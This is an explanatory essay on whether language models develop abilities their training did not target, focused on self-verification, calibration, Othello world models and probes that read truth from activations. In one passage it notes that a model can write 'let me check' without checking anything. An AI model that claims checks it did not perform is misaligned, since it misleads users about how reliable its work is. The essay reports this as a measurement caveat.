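# Whether language models can develop capabilities their training did not target: the case of checking their own outputs

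## What counts as a capability outside the training objective?

Large language models are neural networks that assign probabilities to text. Developers first train them to continue existing passages, and the resulting models can also translate, do arithmetic and write programs. Some can judge whether an answer is correct, even when it is their own. Researchers call this ability self-verification. It is a useful case for studying whether training a model for one thing can give it capabilities that the training did not target.

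In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tested whether language models could check their own answers. They asked a model a question, such as who the first president of the United States was, and let it write an answer. Then they showed the same model the question and its answer, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and measured the probability the model gave to "(A)", which they named P(True). Across trivia, arithmetic and programming tasks, their largest model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. That model had 52 billion parameters.

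Except in one side experiment, these models had been trained only to continue text. During that training, a model predicts existing passages and does not write answers, so the training could not have scored its judgments of its own answers. The prompts often included a few solved examples, but these do not change the model's parameters.

### What each stage of training scores

Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position in a passage the model gives a probability to each token that might come next, and training nudges the parameters so that the token that did come next gets more. This is next-token prediction. For a passage of N tokens the penalty, or loss, is

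$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A token to which the model assigned 90% probability adds 0.11 to the summed loss, and one to which it assigned 1% adds 4.6. The formula does not measure whether the text is true. If a web page states that Lincoln was the first president, a model that predicts "Lincoln" there has a lower loss. Some critics conclude from this that prediction can never teach a model what is true.

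A model with only this kind of training is called a base model. Most companies keep their training text private, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The main stage used 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% came from web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs, about 7% from computer code and 0.04% from Wikipedia and Wikibooks.

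Post-training is all the training that follows the base model, and it changes what the model is scored on. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same loss but applies it to example responses to requests. Preference tuning uses pairs of responses and scores how strongly the model favours the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes its own responses, and either people or a second model trained to imitate their ratings will rate them.

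Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the ratings with a program that gives a fixed reward if the model's answer is correct and zero otherwise. *Tulu 3* (2024), an account of post-training for open models, introduced the name. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the method works only where someone can verify outputs objectively, so developers use it mostly for mathematics and code. RLVR gives no separate credit for the chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the answer. If a model writes "let me check that" halfway through and finds a mistake, the check increases the reward only if it turns a wrong final answer into a right one.

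Developers can also train models directly to check their own outputs. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes models trained solely to judge whether their own solutions were correct. For those models, self-verification is the training objective. Whether a capability lies outside the objective therefore depends on the training run and can't be settled for language models in general.

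### Three meanings of "unrelated"

When people call a capability unrelated to the training objective, they might mean that training never scored it, that it does nothing to lower the loss, or that the training text contains no examples of it. People conflate these claims, but the evidence for each is very different.

The claim that training never scored the ability is the easiest to establish and the least surprising. Next-token prediction scores only token probabilities, so a base model's arithmetic and translation are also unscored in this sense. P(True) in the Anthropic experiment clearly qualifies as unscored.

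An ability that training did not target can still help a model predict text. Suppose a page of marked homework reads "7 × 8 = 54" and the next token is the teacher's verdict, "wrong". A model that can check the multiplication will give "wrong" a higher probability and so have a lower loss. Being able to spot the mistake would also help a model predict a token or two in an erratum, a hostile book review or a forum reply that begins "actually, no".

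Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give a subtler example in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, about a model's confidence in its own answers. Suppose that on some set of questions a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by moving some probability to other answers. In a simplified version with just two possible answers, the average loss falls from 0.696 to 0.673 when the model lowers its probability for that answer from 70% to 60%. The loss therefore falls when the model's confidence matches its accuracy, even though nobody scored the model on knowing how often it is right.

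Checking can be rare in training text and still add up to many examples. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used a language model to search 200,000 random documents from two collections of mathematical text, OpenWebMath and FineMath, for passages that verify a result ("Let's verify this result by...") and passages that abandon a failing approach. Both were infrequent, and the researchers concluded that ordinary pretraining gives a model limited exposure to such behaviour. However, Olmo 3 trained on 152 billion tokens of FineMath, so if even one token in a thousand belonged to a check, the model would have read 152 million tokens of checking from that source alone.

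Recent base models have seen many more examples of checking, because their developers added them to the training data. After the main stage, Olmo 3 went through "midtraining" on another 100 billion tokens, still before any post-training. About 840 million of these were what Ettinger and colleagues call meta-reasoning data. They took mathematics and coding problems, added notes on common pitfalls and ways to verify a solution, and had two OpenAI models write out reasoning for tasks such as debugging a program. In a small trial run, adding this data raised the score on one mathematics benchmark by about 14 points. The midtraining loss covered every token of those checks, so the claim that nobody trained for self-checking is much weaker for Olmo 3 than for the Anthropic models of 2022. The loss still did not score the model's verdict on its own answers.

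Self-verification in a base model is outside the training objective in the sense that training never scored it. But it is very probably of some use for prediction, and it appears in the training text.

### Two meanings of "emergent"

Papers on this subject often call such abilities emergent, a word they use in two largely unrelated senses. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined an emergent ability as one that large models have and small models lack, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small ones. Other researchers use the word for any ability that a model was not explicitly trained to have. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, found both uses in the literature and were satisfied with neither. They argue that emergence in complexity science requires a new and simpler description of how a system works,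 and that the word "learning" would cover most of what people report about language models.

Their example of the scale-based use is three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. How sudden this improvement looks depends partly on how the sums are marked. A sum counts as right only if every digit is right, so steady improvement on individual digits can produce a sharp rise in correct sums. A model that gets each of three digits right 50% of the time scores about 12%, while one that gets each right 93% of the time scores 80%. A follow-up study found that several of the reported jumps smoothed out under more gradual measures, though others doubt that this holds in general.

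The scale-based definition applies whether or not the model was trained on the ability, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) states. A model trained on addition could still improve at it suddenly, and an ability that is a by-product of training can grow gradually. Nakkiran and colleagues say in a footnote that by calling calibration "emergent" they mean only that it is a by-product of training, and "by-product" is the better word.

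Self-correction appears to be a by-product that develops gradually. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested 40 snapshots of OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, taken at different points in training. The researchers gave each snapshot a chain of thought that led to a wrong answer, added the word "Wait," and let it continue. Later snapshots recovered from more of the errors. Accuracy and the logarithm of training compute had an average correlation of 0.76 across tasks, and no threshold is needed to explain the improvement.

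### Having an ability, using it and showing it when asked

Without a cue such as "Wait," a model may never show what it can do. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines capability in a way that allows for this. A model has a capability if its average score on a range of questions and prompts is well above a baseline, and stays there when their wording changes slightly. The capability is latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) can bring it out. It is absent if the model needs further training to acquire it.

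A model can be able to check its own answers but rarely do so unless asked. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched the solutions of 21 post-trained open models for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong". They found them in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families. Yet when the researchers asked for a verdict outright, Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models showed some ability to improve on their own answers by filtering them. The phrase count can also overstate how often models check, since a model can write "let me check" without checking anything.

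The cue "Wait," used in some tests is a strong hint that something has gone wrong. In the Essential AI experiments the hint was always correct, because every chain of thought ended in a wrong answer. The experiments show that partly trained base models can repair an error after the cue, but not whether the same cue would make a model abandon a right answer. This matters because a checker that rejects right answers may be worse than no checker.

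### Measuring a checker

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. A checker, which could be the same model, then accepts or rejects each answer.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 54 | 20 | 74 |
| Rejected | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The checker's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are correct, is 74% (54 acceptances and 20 rejections). Its precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, is 73% (54 out of 74). Its false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts, is 50% (20 out of 40), so it misses half of all mistakes despite its 74% accuracy.

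A stricter checker might accept only 34 of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. It also gives 74 correct verdicts, so its accuracy is the same, but its precision is 100% and its false positive rate is zero. It is far better for anyone who wants to act only on accepted answers and can tolerate losing 26 right ones. Lu and colleagues therefore compare checkers by verifier gain, which is precision minus the share of all answers that are right. The lenient checker gains 13 percentage points (73 minus 60) and the strict one gains 40 (100 minus 60). Verifier gain has a practical meaning because, if a model keeps producing answers until the checker accepts one, the share of final answers that are right approaches the checker's precision.

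Two further properties matter for the many checkers that, like P(True), give a probability instead of a yes or no. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a checker is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it rates at 70% are right. Discrimination is how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

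Suppose a checker assigns a 60% chance of being right to each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. The checker is perfectly calibrated, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Every comparison between them is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. A checker that assigned 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC of 1, but its calibration would be very poor, because none of the answers it rated at 98% would be right.

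Kadavath and colleagues also report the Brier score, which reflects both properties. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. The checker that always says 60% scores 0.24, better than the 0.38 of the checker that separates the answers perfectly. But anyone who noticed the second checker's pattern could easily correct for it by accepting the answers it rates at 99% and rejecting the rest. No adjustment could make a constant rating of 60% distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

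## Does the training objective limit what a model can learn?

Next-token prediction rewards a model for matching text, and plenty of text is false. Several linguists and philosophers conclude that this training cannot give a model any ability to tell truth from falsehood, however well the model writes. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. Training adjusts a base model only to give high probability to the text that comes next.
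2. Probable text and true text are not the same.
3. So nothing in the training gives the model a capacity to assess truth.

The first two statements are correct, but the conclusion follows only if a model can't acquire a capacity that its training objective doesn't score. Critics defend that assumption in different ways, and some of them actually defend a narrower claim.

### The case against

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, claim that a model trained only on form, the observable part of language such as marks on a page, cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intention a speaker can use e to communicate. Text contains expressions but no intentions, they argue, so a model that sees only text has nothing from which to learn the pairing.

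Bender and Koller illustrate their claim with an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable and listens to two English speakers on separate islands. The octopus is very good at statistics, and it learns to predict one islander's replies so well that it can cut the cable and impersonate that person. It can manage small talk, and when the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, "Cool idea, great job!" is a convincing enough reply. Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it has never connected the word "stick" with any object. Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" But their claim is about every possible model that learns from text alone, so one weak model's failure adds little support.

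A second thought experiment, closer to self-checking, involves a model that has read all the Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no record of what any program does, and is then asked to run a program. Bender and Koller think it must fail, because the code contains no information about how to execute it. Colleagues objected that real code includes unit tests, which specify the output a function should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if a human developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

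That condition seems too strong. A test that add(2, 3) returns 5 is just more text to predict, like the page of marked homework. A model that can work out the sum will predict the "5" better than one that can't, even if it is never told that the line is a test.

Bender and Koller's conclusion is also about meaning, and they warn against confusing what a speaker intends with what is true. They allow that a system might translate accurately without understanding either language. By the same reasoning, a sceptic could accept that a model checks sums reliably and still deny that it understands them.

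In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) separates the "bare-bones" model, which only assigns probabilities to tokens, from the chatbot that developers build around it. Asking the bare-bones model who first walked on the Moon amounts to asking which words usually come next in such a sentence. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer for the same reason that "the Shire" is a good answer to where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring, although one fact is about the world and the other is about a novel. Shanahan considers whether training might still produce internal mechanisms that deserve the name "knowledge". He argues that any such mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of the words the model predicts, because the model has no external reality to compare its words with and no other outside standard, such as agreement with other speakers.

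This reason supports less than he claims. A model that cannot look things up is limited in what new information it can get, but it can still use what it has already learned, just as a person in an empty room can still tell that 7 × 8 is not 54.

Shanahan explains in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that he meant something milder. He writes that he never held that models are merely next-token predictors, and that he wishes he had worded some sentences more carefully. When he denied that models have beliefs, he meant that "belief" is not always a suitable word for a model's output, even where it would suit a person who said the same thing. A simple chatbot, for example, can't go and look at a pot to see whether it is full of water. He thinks the word fits better as systems gain image input, web access, the ability to run code or a robot body. The note does not mention his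 earlier sentence about internal mechanisms, but his point about the word "belief" is compatible with a base model being able to detect a wrong sum.

Another version of the argument uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech without concern for whether it is true. On this view, a chatbot's aim, if it has one, is to sound like a person, so everything it writes is bullshit, including the parts that happen to be true. Supporters can accept that a chatbot is somewhat more likely to write true sentences than false ones, since good human bullshit often contains some truth too. But a speaker who is indifferent to the truth may still be able to recognise it, just as a barrister may know that her client is guilty without caring whether he is.

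### Means and ends

A training objective selects for a result but does not specify how the model achieves it. Natural selection similarly favours whatever leaves more descendants. It produced eyes, although sight is not part of that criterion, because animals that can see are better at finding food and avoiding predators. People can even do long division, which is unlikely to have helped their ancestors have more children, by using abilities that evolved for other purposes.

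In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reply to Shanahan and to a paper by Bender and others that called language models "stochastic parrots". They point out that an investor who cares only about her returns can still have beliefs about companies. Decision theory describes a rational agent with a probability function for what it believes and a utility function for what it wants. Even if the utility function leaves out accuracy, the agent will usually do better with accurate beliefs. In the same way, tracking what is true could help a model predict what comes next.

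In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) compare training to evolution. Training keeps the parameter values that reduce prediction error, much as natural selection keeps traits that help an organism reproduce. The main difference is that mutations are random, whereas training moves each parameter in the direction that reduces the error. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this difference irrelevant to whether a model can represent the world. If anything, it helps their case, because a slightly useful mutation can disappear by chance, while training pushes directly towards small improvements.

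One of their examples also shows how the process can go wrong. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. Natural selection favoured these states because they helped toads catch flies, but they would also respond to a moving pellet. Selection for catching flies produced a detector for features that flies usually have. Similarly, a language model under pressure to track the truth could end up tracking what most people say, or what sounds like an expert.

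A sceptic can accept the argument about means and ends and still object that a model may not have learned an ability just because it would be useful. Levinstein and Herrmann agree, citing theoretical work on situations where accurate beliefs bring no advantage and on others where an organism does better without forming beliefs at all. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. In the same paper, their attempts to tell from a model's activations whether statements were true mostly failed when the statements contained "not".

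Training might put only weak pressure on a model to learn checking. For a rough estimate, suppose the training data includes sums marked by a teacher, half of them correct. A model that can't check a sum gives the teacher's verdict a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69 on that token. A model that can check, and gives the correct verdict a probability of 99%, has a loss of only 0.01. If one token in 10,000 is such a verdict, learning to check lowers the average loss by about 0.00007. Whether a model learns the skill for so small a gain depends on the model's size, the skill's difficulty and how much else there is still to learn.

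False text complicates the incentive further, because a model scores better on it by predicting the mistake. An ideal predictor would track both the facts and which writers get them wrong, but a smaller model might do nearly as well by learning only what each kind of writer tends to say.

Philosophers Downes, Forber and Grzankowski compare two descriptions of a language model in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024). "Number cruncher" is accurate, but people prefer "next-token predictor" because it describes what the numbers are for. The three philosophers argue that the same kind of reasoning justifies going further and describing how the model makes its predictions. Researchers can't work out that further description from the training objective alone. They also have to study what models do and what happens inside them.

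### Abilities that came from prediction

GPT-2 was an early sign that a model trained only to predict text could learn to do other tasks. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) tested it on tasks without any task-specific training (zero-shot testing). When they added "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for a summary, to the end of a news article, the model wrote a summary. The summaries were poor, barely beating three sentences picked at random from the article. GPT-2 also answered only 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly. But it got 63% right among the 1% of questions where it gave its own answer the highest probability, so its probabilities carried some information about when it was right.

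Bender and Koller suggest that the "tl;dr" trick may work because the cue occurs in the same places as phrases like "in summary", so a model could produce summaries without understanding the text. Alternatively, they say, the cue itself may count as a training signal that goes beyond form. The first suggestion is plausible, but the second is harder to accept because GPT-2's parameters did not change when it processed the cue. The cue could select an ability the model already had, but that ability must have come from earlier training.

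Summaries reveal little about what happens inside a model, so Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used a setting where they could check. In *Emergent World Representations*, they trained a small GPT model to predict the next move in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, which flips the trapped discs to the mover's colour. The model saw only lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", with each square as one token. Nobody gave it the rules or told it that there was a board.

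After the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorised games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. This removed a quarter of all possible games, and the error rate was still 0.02%.

They then looked for the board inside the model using probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal activations. Here, the probes predicted whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe was wrong on about 26% when they applied it to a network with random parameters, so most of the information came from training, not the probe.

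A probe can find information that the model never uses. Li and colleagues therefore altered the activations so that the probe read a board with one disc flipped, and checked whether the model's predictions changed to match. If the new board allowed ten legal moves, they took the model's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missing. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports that, over 1,000 positions, the alteration reduced the average number of errors relative to the new board from 2.72 to 0.12. The method even worked for boards that no legal game could reach.

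Nanda and colleagues also found a simpler way to read the board. Li's team had needed a fairly complex probe, because a linear one, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, did badly. The model recorded discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, so the pattern for a black disc changed every turn. When Nanda and colleagues looked for "mine" and "yours" instead, a linear probe got up to 99.6% of squares right. They could then flip a disc by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors.

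Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on the game and concluded that all of them had learned the board layout, with very similar internal features. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can read the board even from a model with one layer. But Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the model they studied often worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board, perhaps because simpler rules are enough when few squares remain empty. Altering the model's internal representation of the board still changed its moves in these late positions, so it probably used several methods at once. Goldstein and Levinstein cite later research suggesting that the model gets from the board to its moves through thousands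 of narrow rules instead of a few general ones.

A model can learn things its training objective does not score. Othello-GPT's training did not score knowledge of the board, but the model learned to represent the board and use that representation to predict moves. However, Othello is an unusually favourable case. Every prediction depends on the board, so tracking it always helps, and the training games contain no illegal moves. In ordinary text, truth matters to only some predictions, and much of what people write is wrong.

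The list of moves also fully determines the board, just as the numbers 7 and 8 determine their product. This makes Othello a good precedent for checking arithmetic or a short program, where the text contains everything the checker needs. But a model can't compute from the question whether Burundi is south of Rwanda. It must have learned this from what people wrote, and given more weight to the writers who were right.

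### Marks that the objective leaves

A training objective can affect abilities that it did not target. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a cipher that shifts every letter along the alphabet. The decoding procedure is the same for every message, so a program that followed it would do equally well on all of them. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the correct answer was probable text and only 13% when it was improbable. It had learned something about the cipher, but its answers were still biased towards probable text.

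McCoy's team repeated the tests in 2024 on o1, a model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. o1 did much better than earlier models on many of the tasks, especially unusual versions of familiar ones. But it was still more accurate, and wrote less reasoning, when the answer or the task was probable, so post-training had reduced the effect of the original objective but not removed it.

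If the same bias affects a model's verdicts, the model will tend to accept wrong answers that look ordinary and reject right answers that look strange. A test of self-checking that uses only familiar questions could miss this, because the probable answer to a familiar question is usually correct.

A model can fail to learn a skill it was trained on directly, even though it can pick up others that nobody intended. Bender and Koller describe two studies of BERT, a Google model from 2018 that learned mainly by filling in missing words. In both studies, researchers had also trained BERT on the task being tested. On a test of understanding arguments, it did surprisingly well until researchers added negated versions of the items, so that individual words no longer revealed the answer. Its score then fell to chance. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, BERT relied on how many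 words the two sentences shared, and it did much worse than chance on examples designed so that this shortcut would fail.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

Defenders of language models often answer sceptics by pointing to "emergent" abilities, which are said to appear suddenly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reported such jumps, but *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of them resulted from researchers' choice of scoring. More than 92% of the jumps that others had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under one of two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

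Whether the abilities arrived suddenly or gradually matters for predicting what the next model will be able to do, but it has little bearing on whether an objective limits what a model can learn, because next-token prediction produced them either way.

The argument has since moved towards what "emergent" should mean, the subject of the 2025 paper by Krakauer and colleagues. Goldstein and Levinstein, writing in 2026, use the word for by-products of training, and they treat several of these as evidence against the view that models only parrot text. Coding is a weak example, because the research they cite is about Codex, which OpenAI trained to predict public code from GitHub. A better example is GPT-3 picking up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which its developers had not trained it to do. Even so, ordinary text is full of lists, tables and worked exercises, and a model that can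 continue their patterns will predict them better.

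## How can predicting text teach a model to separate true statements from false ones?

The text that language models learn from mixes facts with mistakes, lies and fiction, usually without labels. Yet since 2022 several research groups have found that they can often tell from a model's internal activations whether the statement it is reading is true. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that next-token prediction might produce this signal because false statements tend to appear near other false statements, so a model that recognises one can better predict what follows. They call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis.

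### Reading truth from activations

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, assembled 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general science. One false statement was "Ice sinks in water due to its higher density". They fed each statement to a language model, recorded its activations, and trained a probe (here a small neural network) to use them to predict whether the statement was true. They tested the probe only on topics left out of its training. Using activations from each model's best layer, the probe was right 71% of the time for Meta's OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B, where guessing would score 50%. When they showed OPT a few labelled examples and asked it whether statements were true, it scored 54%.

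The probe detected something other than the sentence's probability. OPT assigned "The Earth is flat" more than 10,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates", presumably because people write the first sentence more often. The probe gave the first sentence a 3% chance of being true and the second a 62% chance.

The probe was less accurate on sentences that OPT had written itself. On 245 of these, about half of them true, no layer gave more than 64% accuracy, because the probe labeled about 70% of them true. Raising the threshold for "true" raised the best layer's accuracy to 71%.

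Labels leave open whether the probe found a distinction in the model or learned one from the labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, did without them. They took a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?", wrote it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the activations for both versions. They subtracted each group's average, so that a probe could not just detect the word "Yes". Then they searched for a linear probe whose two outputs, the probabilities that each version is true, minimised

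$$\left[p_{\text{yes}} - (1 - p_{\text{no}})\right]^2 + \min(p_{\text{yes}}, p_{\text{no}})^2$$

The first term of the penalty is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term stops the probe from assigning 50% to everything. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 have a total penalty of 0.05, while outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 have a total penalty of 0.25.

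Across ten datasets and five models, this method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. But only one of the models, GPT-J, was an ordinary next-token predictor, and the method scored lowest on it, at 62% compared with 56% for its own answers. Properties other than truth can also belong to exactly one answer in each pair. If a prompt mentions somebody's opinion, "agrees with that person" would satisfy the formula equally well. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes more generally that the most prominent feature of this kind may not be the knowledge researchers are looking for.

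Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used a simpler probe. They averaged a Llama 2 model's activations over true statements, did the same for false ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, often called a truth direction, and the probe measures how far along it a new statement's activations lie. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained on number comparisons ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. The two sets of statements share almost no vocabulary, so the probes probably relied on something closely related to truth.

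Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the direction only tracked how probable the text was. They trained another probe on non-factual passages that ended in either a very likely token or an unlikely one. This probe separated true statements from false ones well when the true statements were also the probable ones, but it did worse than chance on some sets where they were not. Negated statements are an example, since the largest model gave "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in".

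### Reliable and unreliable writers

Azaria and Mitchell had already suggested why telling true statements from false ones would help a model predict text. After "The sun orbits the Earth", the text is likely to go on to say that this is an old misconception, while after "The Earth orbits the sun", it may move on to the other planets.

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) focuses on who is writing. No single source is right about everything, but sources that are usually right may share a formal style or agree on certain facts. A model could group these sources into what the paper calls a truthful persona. When a writer who fits this persona turns to a new subject, the model could then predict the kind of thing reliable people say about it.

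Their first evidence came from Alpaca, a post-trained model, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A probe given only the activations for the question predicted, better than chance, whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful. Fine-tuning Alpaca on truthful answers raised its share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, and fine-tuning it on untruthful ones lowered the share to 10%. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not help. These results look like a switch between personas. However, many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so a model could also give more truthful answers by learning to say "no". On a separate set of misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

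To test where the persona comes from, Joshi and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they trained a small transformer from scratch on equations by invented authors. Each operator had a correct meaning and an incorrect one, so the same symbol applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 or 1. When two authors were reliable on all operators and two were unreliable on all of them, a probe could predict whether the model would answer truthfully, even for operators absent from the probe's training data. Prediction was harder when each author was reliable on a different set of operators, so the general signal depended on the same authors being right about many operators.

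However, a persona is a crude way to check statements. A model that relies on one can recognize an untrustworthy page but can't tell which of its sentences are false, and it would miss an error in a good encyclopedia.

According to the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, statements that appear together tend to be all true or all false, regardless of writing style. For example, if a page states that the moon landing was a hoax, a claim that the Earth is flat is more likely to follow, even if the author writes like a professor. To use this pattern to predict the next statement, a model has to compare the hoax claim with what it has learned elsewhere and detect the conflict.

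Ravfogel and colleagues looked for such clustering in a collection of documents whose annotators had marked whether each mentioned event happened. Of the 71,274 mentions with a definite verdict, 2.09% were certainly false. If these were scattered at random, 0.044% of pairs from the same document would consist of two false mentions. The actual figure was 0.09%, which means that finding one false mention raises the chance that another mention in the same document is false from about 2% to about 4%.

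This support is weaker than it seems because the annotators judged events only by what the text said, as Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) explain in *MAVEN-Fact*. If an article correctly reports that an army never reached a city, the arrival counts as a certainly false event even though the sentence is true. The count therefore shows that denials cluster, which could happen even if every sentence in the corpus were true. The documents also come from Wikipedia, according to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), who built the underlying collection and describe it in *MAVEN*, although Ravfogel and colleagues call them news articles. False claims probably do cluster on the web, where some sites specialise in them, but testing that would require documents whose claims someone had checked against other sources.

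### What a predictor gains by knowing

Ravfogel and colleagues calculated the possible benefit in an artificial world where every subject has one correct attribute. Each training example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. If the attributes are capitals, one example could be "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Each example also has a hidden variable, T. With probability ρ, T is 1 and both attributes are correct. Otherwise, T is 0 and both are drawn at random from the A possible attributes.

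The benefit comes at the fourth token. A model that has learned the facts but ignores T should give the correct attribute a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/A, and every other attribute (1 − ρ)/A. A model that knows T can be certain of the correct attribute in a true sequence, and should give every attribute a probability of 1/A in a false one. As A grows, the difference between their average losses approaches

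$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

This is the binary entropy of ρ, measured in bits (1 bit is a loss of 0.69 in natural logarithms).

If ρ = 0.8, then in a true sequence the model that ignores T gives 80% probability to a token it could have predicted with certainty, which adds log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 bits, to its loss. In a false sequence, it spreads only 20% of its probability over the random attributes when it could have spread all of it, which adds log₂(1/0.2), or 2.32 bits. True sequences are four times as common as false ones, so the average extra loss is 0.72 bits.

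| Share of true sequences (ρ) | Extra loss on a true sequence | Extra loss on a false sequence | Average saving from knowing T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 2.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |

The model isn't given T, but it can infer T from the first pair. With hundreds of possible attributes, a random one is almost never correct, so a model that compares "Paris" with the capital it has memorised for France can tell almost for certain whether to trust the rest. In real text, a single mistake is much weaker evidence about the next sentence, so the improvement in prediction must be smaller.

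### How one layer can detect a mismatch

A transformer, the kind of network used in most current language models, represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers. Its attention step adds information from earlier tokens to the vector at the current position. Ravfogel and colleagues reduced the transformer to a single layer that gives all tokens so far equal weight, and trained only the matrix that determines what each token contributes.

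After training, a subject such as "France" contributed a positive signal for its correct attribute, Paris, and a negative signal for France itself. The attribute "Paris" contributed the reverse: positive for France and negative for Paris. For the false pair "France Rome", the two tokens together add

$$k_1 v_{\text{Italy}} - k_2 v_{\text{France}} + k_3 v_{\text{Paris}} - k_4 v_{\text{Rome}}$$

Each v is the vector for one country or capital, and the k coefficients are positive strengths. For "France Paris", France replaces Italy and Paris replaces Rome, so the terms cancel in pairs, and they cancel completely if the strengths are equal. The squared length of this contribution is 2k₁k₂ + 2k₃k₄ greater for a false pair than for a true one.

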